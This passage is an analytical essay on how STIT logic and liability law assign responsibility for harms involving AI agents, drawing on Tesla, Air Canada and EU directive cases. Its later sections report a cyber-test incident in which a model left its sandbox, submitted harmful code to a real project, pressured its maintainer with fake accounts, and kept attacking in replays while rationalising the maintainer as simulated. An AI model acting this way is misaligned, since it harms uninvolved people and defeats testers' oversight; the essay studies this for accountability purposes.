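That is, A happened, the agent could have guaranteed that it did not, and the agent ought to have done so. The formula distinguishes a lifeguard from a passer-by, so deontic STIT handles omissions better than it handles the other conditions. Like Ramírez Abarca's definitions, the formula is too narrow. It does not cover a lifeguard who stays in her chair when a rescue would probably, but not certainly, have succeeded, even though a court could find that her failure caused the death.

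An omission may also count as a cause from one point of view and not from another. In an example from Hart and Honoré, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while a world food authority blames the government for not building up reserves. They disagree because the peasant takes the lack of reserves for granted, while the authority expects droughts. A modeller would have to decide which expectations to use, much as Canavotto does when she marks some actions as an agent's default behaviour.

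All three alleged defects in the Model S were missing features, but Tesla could not defend itself as a bystander, because it had designed and sold the car. A duty to act mattered more for the claim about warnings. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers of a danger as obvious as speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone. It added that McGee had never read the owner's manual, so a better manual would have made no difference.

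Whether Tesla was passively responsible depends on which alternatives the model includes. If Tesla had never sold McGee the car, he could not have crashed it, but in that sense every manufacturer is passively responsible for every crash of its cars. If the only alternative is adding the missing features, Tesla may not be passively responsible, because even with a geofence McGee could have dropped his phone and run the stop sign while driving without Autopilot. The jury had to decide whether better safeguards would probably have prevented the crash, not whether they certainly would have.

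### Dividing the fault

When several parties contribute to a harm, American juries commonly assign each a percentage of the fault. In *Benavides*, the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% came to about $42.6 million. According to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), McGee will not pay his 67%, about $86 million, because he was not a defendant. The claimants will not recover that share, apart from whatever he paid in the settlement. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of conduct far worse than ordinary negligence for punitive damages.

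Basic STIT does not divide responsibility into percentages, but Mu and Najib's method for the two vehicles in the snow does. To apply it here, suppose that an attentive driver would certainly have avoided the crash, and that the missing safeguards would have prevented it with probability p even if the driver was distracted:

| Driver | Safeguards | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| attentive | present or missing | 0 |
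| distracted | present | 1 − p |
| distracted | missing | 1 |

Each party's share is the average amount by which its fault raises the probability of a crash. McGee's distraction raises it by 1 − p with the safeguards and by 1 without them, so his share is 1 − p/2. The missing safeguards raise it by 0 with an attentive driver and by p with a distracted one, so Tesla's share is p/2. If p is two thirds, McGee's share is 67% and Tesla's is 33%, as the jury decided.

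The match is a coincidence, as nothing suggests that the jurors estimated p. On these assumptions, the method can never put Tesla's share above half, however reckless its design. The American Law Institute's factors for dividing liability include both the strength of each party's causal connection to the harm and its awareness of the risk. A jury that thought Tesla had knowingly ignored the danger could therefore have given it more than half. To match this, the method would need a separate measure of fault and a rule for combining it with the causal measure.

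Tesla argued that even if it bore some fault, McGee's share should be much closer to 100% than 67%. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and that Tesla planned to appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. If the court decides that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, Tesla will owe nothing, and the legal result will match that of basic STIT.

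## Who answers for what an AI system saw to?

In *Benavides*, the victims could bring a claim against the person whose driving made the crash certain. Nobody can sue an AI agent, which owns nothing and has no standing in court. So if the database agent deletes the table while the backup is corrupt, the owner of the data may establish that the agent saw to the loss and still not know who must explain it, who deserves blame for it or who has to pay. Answering those questions requires connecting the agent's act to a person or a company.

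### Influence

In STIT logic, the operator cannot see to it that the agent will see to the loss, even by acting first. More generally, no choice by an agent a can guarantee that another agent b will later see to an outcome A.

1. When b sees to A, A is not yet settled, so A is false on at least one history through that moment.
2. On that history, b does not see to A.
3. That history had not yet divided from the others when a chose, so it lies in the option a took.
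4. So a's choice did not guarantee that b would see to A.

Shi proves a similar result for turn-taking games, in which no player can be responsible for seeing to another player's responsibility.

To get around the problem, Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, set aside the choices that go against the second agent's preferences. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table, and the second agent likes apples best and pears least. If the first agent eats the apple, the second can still take either remaining fruit, but only the banana is a *rational* choice, meaning one that fits its preferences. The first agent has therefore influenced the second to eat the banana. In general, i influences j to bring about A if i sees to it that every rational choice j can make next would see to A:

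[i dstit]X[j rdstit]A.

Here X means "at the next moment", and [j rdstit]A means that j sees to A if its choice is rational. An influencer can add or remove options, or use threats and rewards to change how attractive they are. The influenced agent is still free in the philosopher G. E. Moore's sense, since it would have acted otherwise if it had chosen to.

Suppose the backup is already corrupt at 11:00, when the operator decides whether to add the instruction "free up space without asking". The developer has trained the agent to put such instructions first, and to ask before deleting if it has none. With the instruction, the agent's only rational choice at noon is to delete, which guarantees the loss; without it, the only rational choice is to ask. By adding the instruction, the operator influences the agent to destroy the data, although only the agent sees to the loss.

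The developer's link to the loss is weaker. Training fixed the agent's preferences but left open whether any operator would write such an instruction, so the developer did not influence the agent to destroy the data. The operator's influence is also fragile. If the backup had become corrupt only at 11:30, the operator would have influenced the agent to delete the table but not to lose the data. And an instruction that raises the probability of deletion to 97% gives the operator influence only if the modeller treats the other 3% as irrational lapses, in which case the guarantee covers only the choices that the modeller calls rational.

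Lorini and Sartor (2015), in *Influence and Responsibility*, use the idea to define a responsibility that falls on whoever causes another agent to commit a violation. They compare it to the liability of accomplices, but their definition of influence does not mention knowledge or intention. The first agent in the fruit example may just have been hungry, and an operator who didn't know that the backup was corrupt counts as much as a saboteur. Criminal law, by contrast, normally requires an accomplice to have meant to help or encourage the offence. One could add knowledge and intention with operators like Ramírez Abarca's. For deliberate sabotage, a closer parallel is the criminal law on using a young child or an unwitting messenger to commit a crime, which treats the child or messenger as an "innocent agent" and the person behind them as the offender. A saboteur who uses an AI agent could fall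 under the same rule, and nobody would have to decide whether software can break the law.

### Employers and chatbots

Most incidents involve no saboteur. For ordinary accidents at work, the law has *vicarious liability*, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their employment, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers usually justify this rule by saying that the employer profits from the work, directs it and can insure against the risk. The same is true of a company that uses an AI agent. But the claimant has to show that the employee committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one because it owes nobody a legal duty.

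In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that a company using a machine where it might have used a human helper should be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. A court would judge the machine by what people expect of a human helper until machines outperform people, and then by what comparable machines can do. For the database agent, the court would ask whether a competent administrator would have deleted the table without checking the backup. This avoids the determinism objection because the court only compares the agent's conduct with a standard and doesn't have to decide whether the agent could have acted otherwise.

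The employer is harder to identify. One company may have trained the model, another built the product and a third written the instructions. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as the employee of any corporation that has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. All three companies could easily meet both conditions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information given by the chatbot on its website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could pay the full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants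 or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

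The chatbot did not see to Moffatt's loss in the STIT sense, because he could still have read the other page or stayed at home. The tribunal held the airline liable anyway, and did not need vicarious liability to do so, because it found that the airline itself had been careless. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, though, and the case was easy because the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot. A claim is harder to win if the company took every reasonable precaution and the system still did harm.

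### Defective software

In the EU, that claimant may not have to prove carelessness, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive counts software as a product but doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. Anyone who sells the product under their own name counts as its manufacturer.

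The directive would not help the company in the database example. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, or loss of data they do not use professionally. Financial losses count only if they result from one of these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, makes the client bear its agent's losses.

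Suppose, then, that the agent looks after a family's photographs and destroys them. The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court will presume some of this for them:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to; or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
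| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

If the family's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the agent's logs. If the manufacturer withholds them, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the manufacturer discloses them but no expert can explain why the model chose to delete, the last row may apply, though courts have yet to decide what counts as "excessively difficult". The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. No row of the table requires the agent to have guaranteed the loss.

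Unlike the Florida court in *Benavides*, the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party also contributed to the damage, although it allows a reduction if the injured person was at fault. A manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims all of their compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

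The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. The delay matters to claimants because a directive binds states, not private companies. Until Austria passes its law, its courts can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

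A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. In certain cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system to produce a harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and gives injured people no claim for compensation.

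The product liability rules leave a clear gap for harm during testing, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Dutch green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

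### Could the system itself be liable?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no minds of their own, so supporters can argue that legal personality would be useful without showing that an AI system is a moral agent. A system with its own funds or insurance would give victims a single defendant, and they could recover damages without having to work out whether the developer, seller or operator was at fault, or even when no human was.

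The main objection is that somebody else has to supply the money. A developer could give the system too little to cover the harm it might do and then tell victims to claim against it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use such entities to avoid liability. Limited companies create a similar temptation, but they have directors whom courts can disqualify or punish. Because software is easy to copy, an operator could also retire a running copy that owed more than it could pay and start another with the same weights and no debts.

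The Commission's expert group concluded that legal personality for AI was unnecessary because existing persons and bodies could answer for the harm. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny it to AI. Compulsory insurance would help victims, as supporters of legal personality argue, but legislators can require operators to insure their AI systems without making those systems persons, just as they require drivers to insure their cars.

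### When nobody saw to the harm

Several parties often act in turn, and sometimes none of them sees to the result in a sense that seems to deserve the name. Shi's games cover cases of this kind in which everyone knows what the others have done so far. Her stricter definition of responsibility for *seeing to* A has two conditions:

1. At every point from the start of the game, the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed A.
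2. The agent made the move that removed the last chance for A to be false.

The first condition concerns what the agent was able to do, whether or not it planned to. Shi avoids judging plans because they may be impossible to observe, and because punishing a plan nobody carried out would be punishing a thought. She also uses counterfactual responsibility, which here means that A happened although at some point in the game the agent could have guaranteed that it would not.

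With only two agents, somebody is always responsible in one of these senses for anything that was not inevitable. Suppose b made the move that removed the last chance for A to be false. If b could have guaranteed A throughout, b is responsible for seeing to A. If at some point b could not guarantee A, then in a finite two-player game of this kind the other agent could have guaranteed at that point that A was false, and so is counterfactually responsible. This proof does not extend to cases that involve chance, such as the two vehicles in the snow.

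A third agent is enough to create a responsibility gap. In Shi's Montana clemency case, the third agent was the legislature, where a bill was introduced in 2014 to let the governor decide without the board. The same structure could arise at a company that will lose some data at midnight unless someone restores a copy. An automated checker normally has to approve the restore before an engineer can carry it out, but on the morning before, a manager can let the engineer decide alone.

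| Manager | Checker | Engineer | Data | Responsible for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the rule | refuses | has no say | lost | nobody |
| keeps the rule | approves | does nothing | lost | the engineer |
| keeps the rule | approves | restores | saved | – |
| lets the engineer decide | has no say | does nothing | lost | the engineer |
| lets the engineer decide | has no say | restores | saved | – |

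In the first row, neither the manager nor the checker could have made sure that the data survived, because the engineer might have done nothing. The engineer never got to act. The checker's refusal made the loss certain, but it does not count as seeing to the loss, because in the morning the manager could still have bypassed the checker.

Shi then asks who was responsible for the gap itself. By letting the engineer decide, the manager could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any loss, and so is counterfactually responsible for the gap. The checker is too, since its approval would have had the same effect. If nobody were responsible for a gap, one could ask who was responsible for *that*, and so on. At each step, someone is responsible in at least one of the remaining outcomes. Shi proves that in a game with N possible outcomes, no gap is left after N − 1 steps. For groups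 whose members each act once, *Higher-Order Responsibility* gives a tighter limit on the number of steps, equal to the number of agents.

Responsibility for a gap is a sensible way to criticise a manager who left duties unclear. Shi also compares AI agents to young children, whose guardians may have to answer for them. But some gaps come from the definition of responsibility rather than from the facts. *Higher-Order Responsibility* gives a version of the river example in which two factories decide in turn, and either one's waste is enough to kill the fish. The first factory dumps, the second does not, and the fish die. Nobody is counterfactually responsible, since the second factory might have dumped even if the first had not, so the first factory is responsible only for the gap. Yet it plainly killed the fish, and under Shi's other notion it is responsible for their deaths. The checker is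 a similar case, since its refusal passes the NESS test and most people would start with the refusal when explaining the loss.

### Votes

Committees produce another kind of gap, which philosophers call a *responsibility void*. Suppose three reviewers assess an AI agent for security, accuracy and privacy, and the company releases it if a majority passes it on each criterion. If each reviewer fails it on a different criterion, it still passes all of them by two votes to one, and the company releases an agent that all three consider unacceptable.

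A single voter can rarely guarantee the result of such a procedure. Braham and van Hees, whose work on the NESS test Beckers criticised, therefore use a weaker condition, which asks whether the person did what was most effective in preventing the outcome. Taken literally, this is harsh on honest reviewers, who could have done more to stop the release by failing the agent on every criterion. Braham and van Hees also consider *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome (Jiang and Naumov, 2025, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*). They prove that a procedure of this kind with neither voids nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person decides. Duijf and Van De Putte later worked out exactly when voids occur in such procedures. In separate work, Duijf argues that voids do not arise when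 people decide as competitors, so the place to look for them is cooperation.

Dictatorship is less alarming if the group can choose the dictator. Naumov and Tao studied procedures with several rounds and found that, when everyone has full information, the ones without responsibility gaps are exactly the "elected dictatorships". However events unfold, these procedures reach a step at which one agent can guarantee either result. A company that appoints one person to approve or reject each release has roughly this arrangement. The alternative is to share the decision. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that if people decide in turn and each makes a meaningful contribution, more than one of them will sometimes be responsible. Jiang and Naumov warn that this can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each party blames another.

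### Too few people or too many?

Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for a broader claim about AI. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argue that when an autonomous system does harm, there may be nobody who is a fitting target for punishment or blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes clear that they do not deny that people built the system or that its builders had duties. Such a gap also differs from not knowing whom to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, the crew had left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to establish who was responsible for what.

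Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an *abundance* of responsibility rather than a gap. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to shrug the death off as bad luck. Kiener holds that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation. The driver owes the parents an explanation, which may be only that he did his best and failed. If an AI system had been driving, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user could all owe such an explanation.

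The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the responsibility gap is about blame, while the abundance is about who must answer for the outcome. Both can exist in one incident. If the backup passed every available check, perhaps nobody is to blame for the lost data, yet the operator and the developer can still owe the customer an explanation. Kiener's conditions also need a test of causation. An interface designer who worked carefully on an unrelated screen had an obligation to prevent accidents but did not cause this one, so the NESS test would exclude them. Having too many responsible parties is less of a problem for a victim seeking compensation if each company is liable for the whole amount, because the companies then have to divide it among themselves.

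### Does naming the system protect its makers?

If a review reports that an AI agent saw to a loss, the company behind it may present itself as another victim. Air Canada's defence in *Moffatt* suggests that this worry is realistic. STIT adds to it, because a company could accurately quote one of the logic's consequences and still mislead readers. Only one moment of choice can be the witness to an outcome, so if the agent's choice at noon guaranteed the loss, nothing the developer or the operator did earlier had guaranteed it.

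But people and companies can answer for harms they did not see to, and a finding about what an AI system did can help establish their liability. Similarly, a claimant who relies on vicarious liability has to show what the employee did, because the employer's liability depends on it. A finding that the agent destroyed the photographs on its own would help the family who lost them, since it supports a presumption that the product was defective. The operator's influence over the agent also matters only because of what the agent went on to do.

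The danger is greater when someone divides responsibility into shares. Mu and Najib's shares, for example, add up to the total increase in risk, so any share a reviewer gives the AI agent as a separate party reduces what the developer and the operator would have had. In *Benavides*, the victims could not collect the driver's 67% from Tesla, and a share assigned to software would be even harder to collect. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. A reviewer who uses percentages can follow that advice by giving the agent no share and counting its actions towards the shares of the companies that built and ran it.

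## What can an incident review establish with STIT?

The purpose of a review determines how strong a causal link it has to find. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat can use any factor that made a difference, including those nobody is to blame for. A claimant in court has to prove that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss. A company that has to notify a regulator often needs to show less.

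The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose an AI system misreads a scan, and a doctor who relies on it injures the patient by giving the wrong treatment. The system's error led indirectly to the injury, but the system did not see to it that the patient was injured, because the doctor could have overruled it.

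Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so this reporting duty will cover few incidents before then. A separate rule, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

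Meeting these duties doesn't require a STIT finding, but engineers may still want one because it shows whether any safeguard remained once the system had acted.

### The steps of a review

A reviewer who wants to use STIT alongside the legal tests could proceed in this order:

1. Describe the outcome exactly, including the time by which it had occurred.
2. List the agents and the moments at which they made relevant choices.
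3. Establish which options each agent had at each moment, and state how the review models an AI system's choice.
4. Test whether any choice guaranteed the outcome, and whether the outcome was already settled.
5. Apply the but-for and NESS tests.
6. Record what each agent knew when it chose, leaving out what became known later.
7. Report separately which duties each agent had and whether it broke them.

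Step 4 depends on step 3, but step 5 does not, so a reviewer who cannot decide whether an AI system had real options can still find out what caused the harm.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running two cybersecurity challenges. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

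AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at the challenges between 25 and 28 July, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team discovered the activity on 28 July, after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

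AISI and Anthropic each investigated the model's behaviour and published their findings in October. AISI (2026) concluded that the incident had caused no real-world harm but was still serious. A failed attack like this would probably not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because the Act's definition requires that one of the four results has occurred.

### What the model saw to

An agent can see to an outcome only if the outcome occurs. Since the maintainer refused the code, nobody saw to it that the project contained harmful code. That leaves narrower descriptions of what the model did:

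| Outcome | Did it occur? | Did submitting the code guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code is waiting for the maintainer's decision | yes | yes, unless somebody could have blocked the submission |
| The project's safety depends on the maintainer's decision | yes | yes, on the same condition |
| Harmful code is part of the project | no | no |

The middle row resembles the finding that the database agent exposed the data to loss. It is probably the most useful of the three for engineers, because it identifies the only remaining safeguard. It also holds even though the attack failed.

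To check the condition in the first two rows, a reviewer would have to find out who was on duty at the moment of the submission and what they could do. If an AISI employee could have cut the connection then, the model guaranteed neither outcome, as with the engineer's cancel button. AISI has since been building real-time monitoring into its tests, according to iTnews, so in future somebody will more often be able to intervene.

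The agents include the running copy of Mythos 5, the AISI staff who set up the test, and the maintainer. Anthropic, which trained the model, is also an agent, although its choices came much earlier. The relevant moments include AISI's decision to allow internet access, the submission, and the maintainer's refusal.

On a long task, a model's record of its work eventually becomes too long for it to process, so the software replaces the record with a summary. The summaries in this test used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. A reviewer who examines only the submission would miss the moment when this wording entered the model's input.

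### Replaying the moment of choice

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's full account of its replays. The researchers took the record of the worst case up to just before the submission and had the software summarise it. They replaced the misleading wording with neutral terms, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

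They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the responses of websites and other tools, so no replay could affect anyone. They tested nine different numbers of added statements, from none to all 16, and ran 25 replays with each, or 225 per model.

Adding statements did not make Mythos 5 less likely to continue the attack, and with all 16 it continued in every replay. Continuing includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one. When a section with an explicit instruction not to attack was also added, the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

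If a reviewer identifies the model's options from its tools, these results hardly matter, because nothing in the software forced the model to go on and stopping was therefore an option. If the reviewer instead treats the outputs the model could have sampled as its options, one replay in which it stopped would be enough to show that stopping was possible, provided that the replay used the same input as in July. The 22 replays in which the model obeyed the instruction do not qualify, because its summary in July contained no such instruction, which makes these replays histories through a different moment.

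On the sampling approach, the more reliably a model misbehaves in replays, the less evidence there is that it could have done anything else. Since an agent with no alternative doesn't see to anything, it would be easier to show that a model saw to an attack if it attacked in half of the replays than in all of them. This is a good reason to prefer the tool-based approach in a review, even though that approach has the fault of treating even a one-line script as having options.

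There is better evidence that the model had alternatives at an earlier moment. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, so it took none in the other 34. If the runs began from similar instructions, it was not settled at the start that the model would attack anyone. Stopping seems to have become very unlikely at some point between the start and the submission. Replays from a series of earlier points could help locate that change and show engineers when a monitoring program has to step in.

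Replays are also less informative if the model treats them as unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. In 89% of runs in a related set of simulated tests, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were made up, compared with under 10% for Mythos 5.

### Why sampling cannot prove a guarantee

A guarantee allows no exceptions, and a replay is only a sample. Suppose that each replay has a probability p of ending differently, independently of the others. The probability that n replays show no exception is

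(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. So if 300 replays all end the same way, a reviewer can rule out exception rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but no lower ones. A handy approximation for the highest rate still compatible with the results is 3/n, which works well unless n is small:

| Replays without an exception | Exception rate still possible |
|---|---|
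| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

No number of replays brings the rate down to zero, as a guarantee would require.

By contrast, a single replay in which the outcome fails can be conclusive. If the agent acted as it did before, its choice did not guarantee the outcome, which refutes the first clause of the deliberative operator. If it acted differently, the outcome was not settled, which proves the second clause. Replays can't prove the first clause.

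Replays suit the civil standard of proof better than they suit STIT, because a civil court requires much less than STIT does. If deleting a table leads to data loss in all of 300 faithful replays, and asking first never does, a judge would have little difficulty finding that the deletion probably caused the loss.

The AISI replays tested whether Mythos 5 would go on attacking. They did not test the link between the submission and its effects, because a simulator produced the outside world's reactions. In the real event, the maintainer refused the code, so the submission did not guarantee that the project would accept it.

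Proving a guarantee takes *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program has some property in every state it can reach. In the database case, an engineer might prove that once the server accepts a delete command, the table will be gone within ten minutes. The proof would have to assume that the hardware works and that nobody has permission to cancel the command. If the engineer also shows that the backup is corrupt and no other copy exists, it follows that the data will be lost.

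Such a proof only has to cover the ordinary software that carries out the agent's command, not the language model, because the guarantee concerns what follows from the agent's choice. Verifying that software is far easier than proving anything about billions of weights. But the method fails if the outcome depends on a person or on the open internet, as it did in AISI's case. It also gives a false result if the engineer forgets somebody who could have intervened.

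### What caused the submission

The submission clearly passes the but-for test as a cause of the harmful code reaching the maintainer. So does AISI's decision to allow internet access, because the model could not have reached the project without it. Both also pass the NESS test.

According to Cyber Daily, AISI identified two further factors. AISI had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, which it believed pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave acceptably needed that instruction.

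The replays offer some evidence about whether the missing instruction would have stopped the model. The model stopped in 22 of 25 replays when its summary included an instruction not to attack. With so few replays, the true rate of continuing could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even at 31% the instruction would more likely than not have stopped it. However, these replays also contained all 16 added statements, and the instruction came late in the task. A tester would normally put it in the original instructions, where it might work better, or might no longer work after the model had failed for hours.

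There is no comparable test of the faulty configuration. Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5 and seven other models through 100 simulated challenges, but every challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, so the runs do not show what the models do when a task goes well. Replays with a solvable task could show whether the fault was a but-for cause.

The simulated challenges are more useful for preventing other incidents. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to a target outside the test in 60% of runs:

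| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. The same was true of GPT-5.5, despite its zero in the table. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. An engineer should worry more about a model that stops because an attack is difficult, since it may carry on when the attack becomes easier.

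### What the model knew

In August, AISI was not yet sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The October study addressed this question by comparing models' actions with their answers. Järviniemi and colleagues gave a model the same edited summary but, instead of letting it continue the task, asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

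With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it kept attacking when it continued from the same summary. Six of the seven models compared showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed a gap.

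The replays show that Mythos 5 would have carried on with the attack even with better information. Its lack of information therefore does not explain the attack, and a person in that position would have a weak excuse. The replays do not establish that the model knew in July that it was attacking a real person, because the added statements were not in its input then, and a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it would not have considered while working.

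In the terms of *Interpretation STIT Logic*, Mythos 5 acted as if the maintainer were simulated, whether or not its input indicated otherwise.

The model's stated reasons are closer to what a lawyer would look for in a negligence case. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid and checked how often each appeared when they asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was not real, but many human programmers use such files. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although 2026 was the correct year. Some arguments were circular. For instance, the model reasoned that the organisers would never have it attack a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

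All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than the other models compared. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning" that probably favours completing the task. They acknowledge that they lack the information about the model's training needed to confirm this explanation. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which no one can fully verify.

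A reviewer should therefore record separately the information the model had, the statements it produced, and how it behaved when the information changed. In STIT logics of knowledge, only the information an agent had bears directly on whether it knew something.

### Whose duty, and by what standard?

The model had instructions identifying its target and a list of what was out of bounds. The maintainer was not on that list, but testers cannot be expected to list every stranger on the internet. Judged by the purpose of the task, the submission clearly breached a rule for the software. It did not breach a legal duty, because Mythos 5 cannot owe one.

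AISI and Anthropic can owe legal duties. A court would ask whether a careful tester would have allowed internet access without watching the connection, and perhaps whether a careful developer would have supplied the model for such a test. The reviews do not answer these questions, and neither would a finding that the model saw to the submission. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

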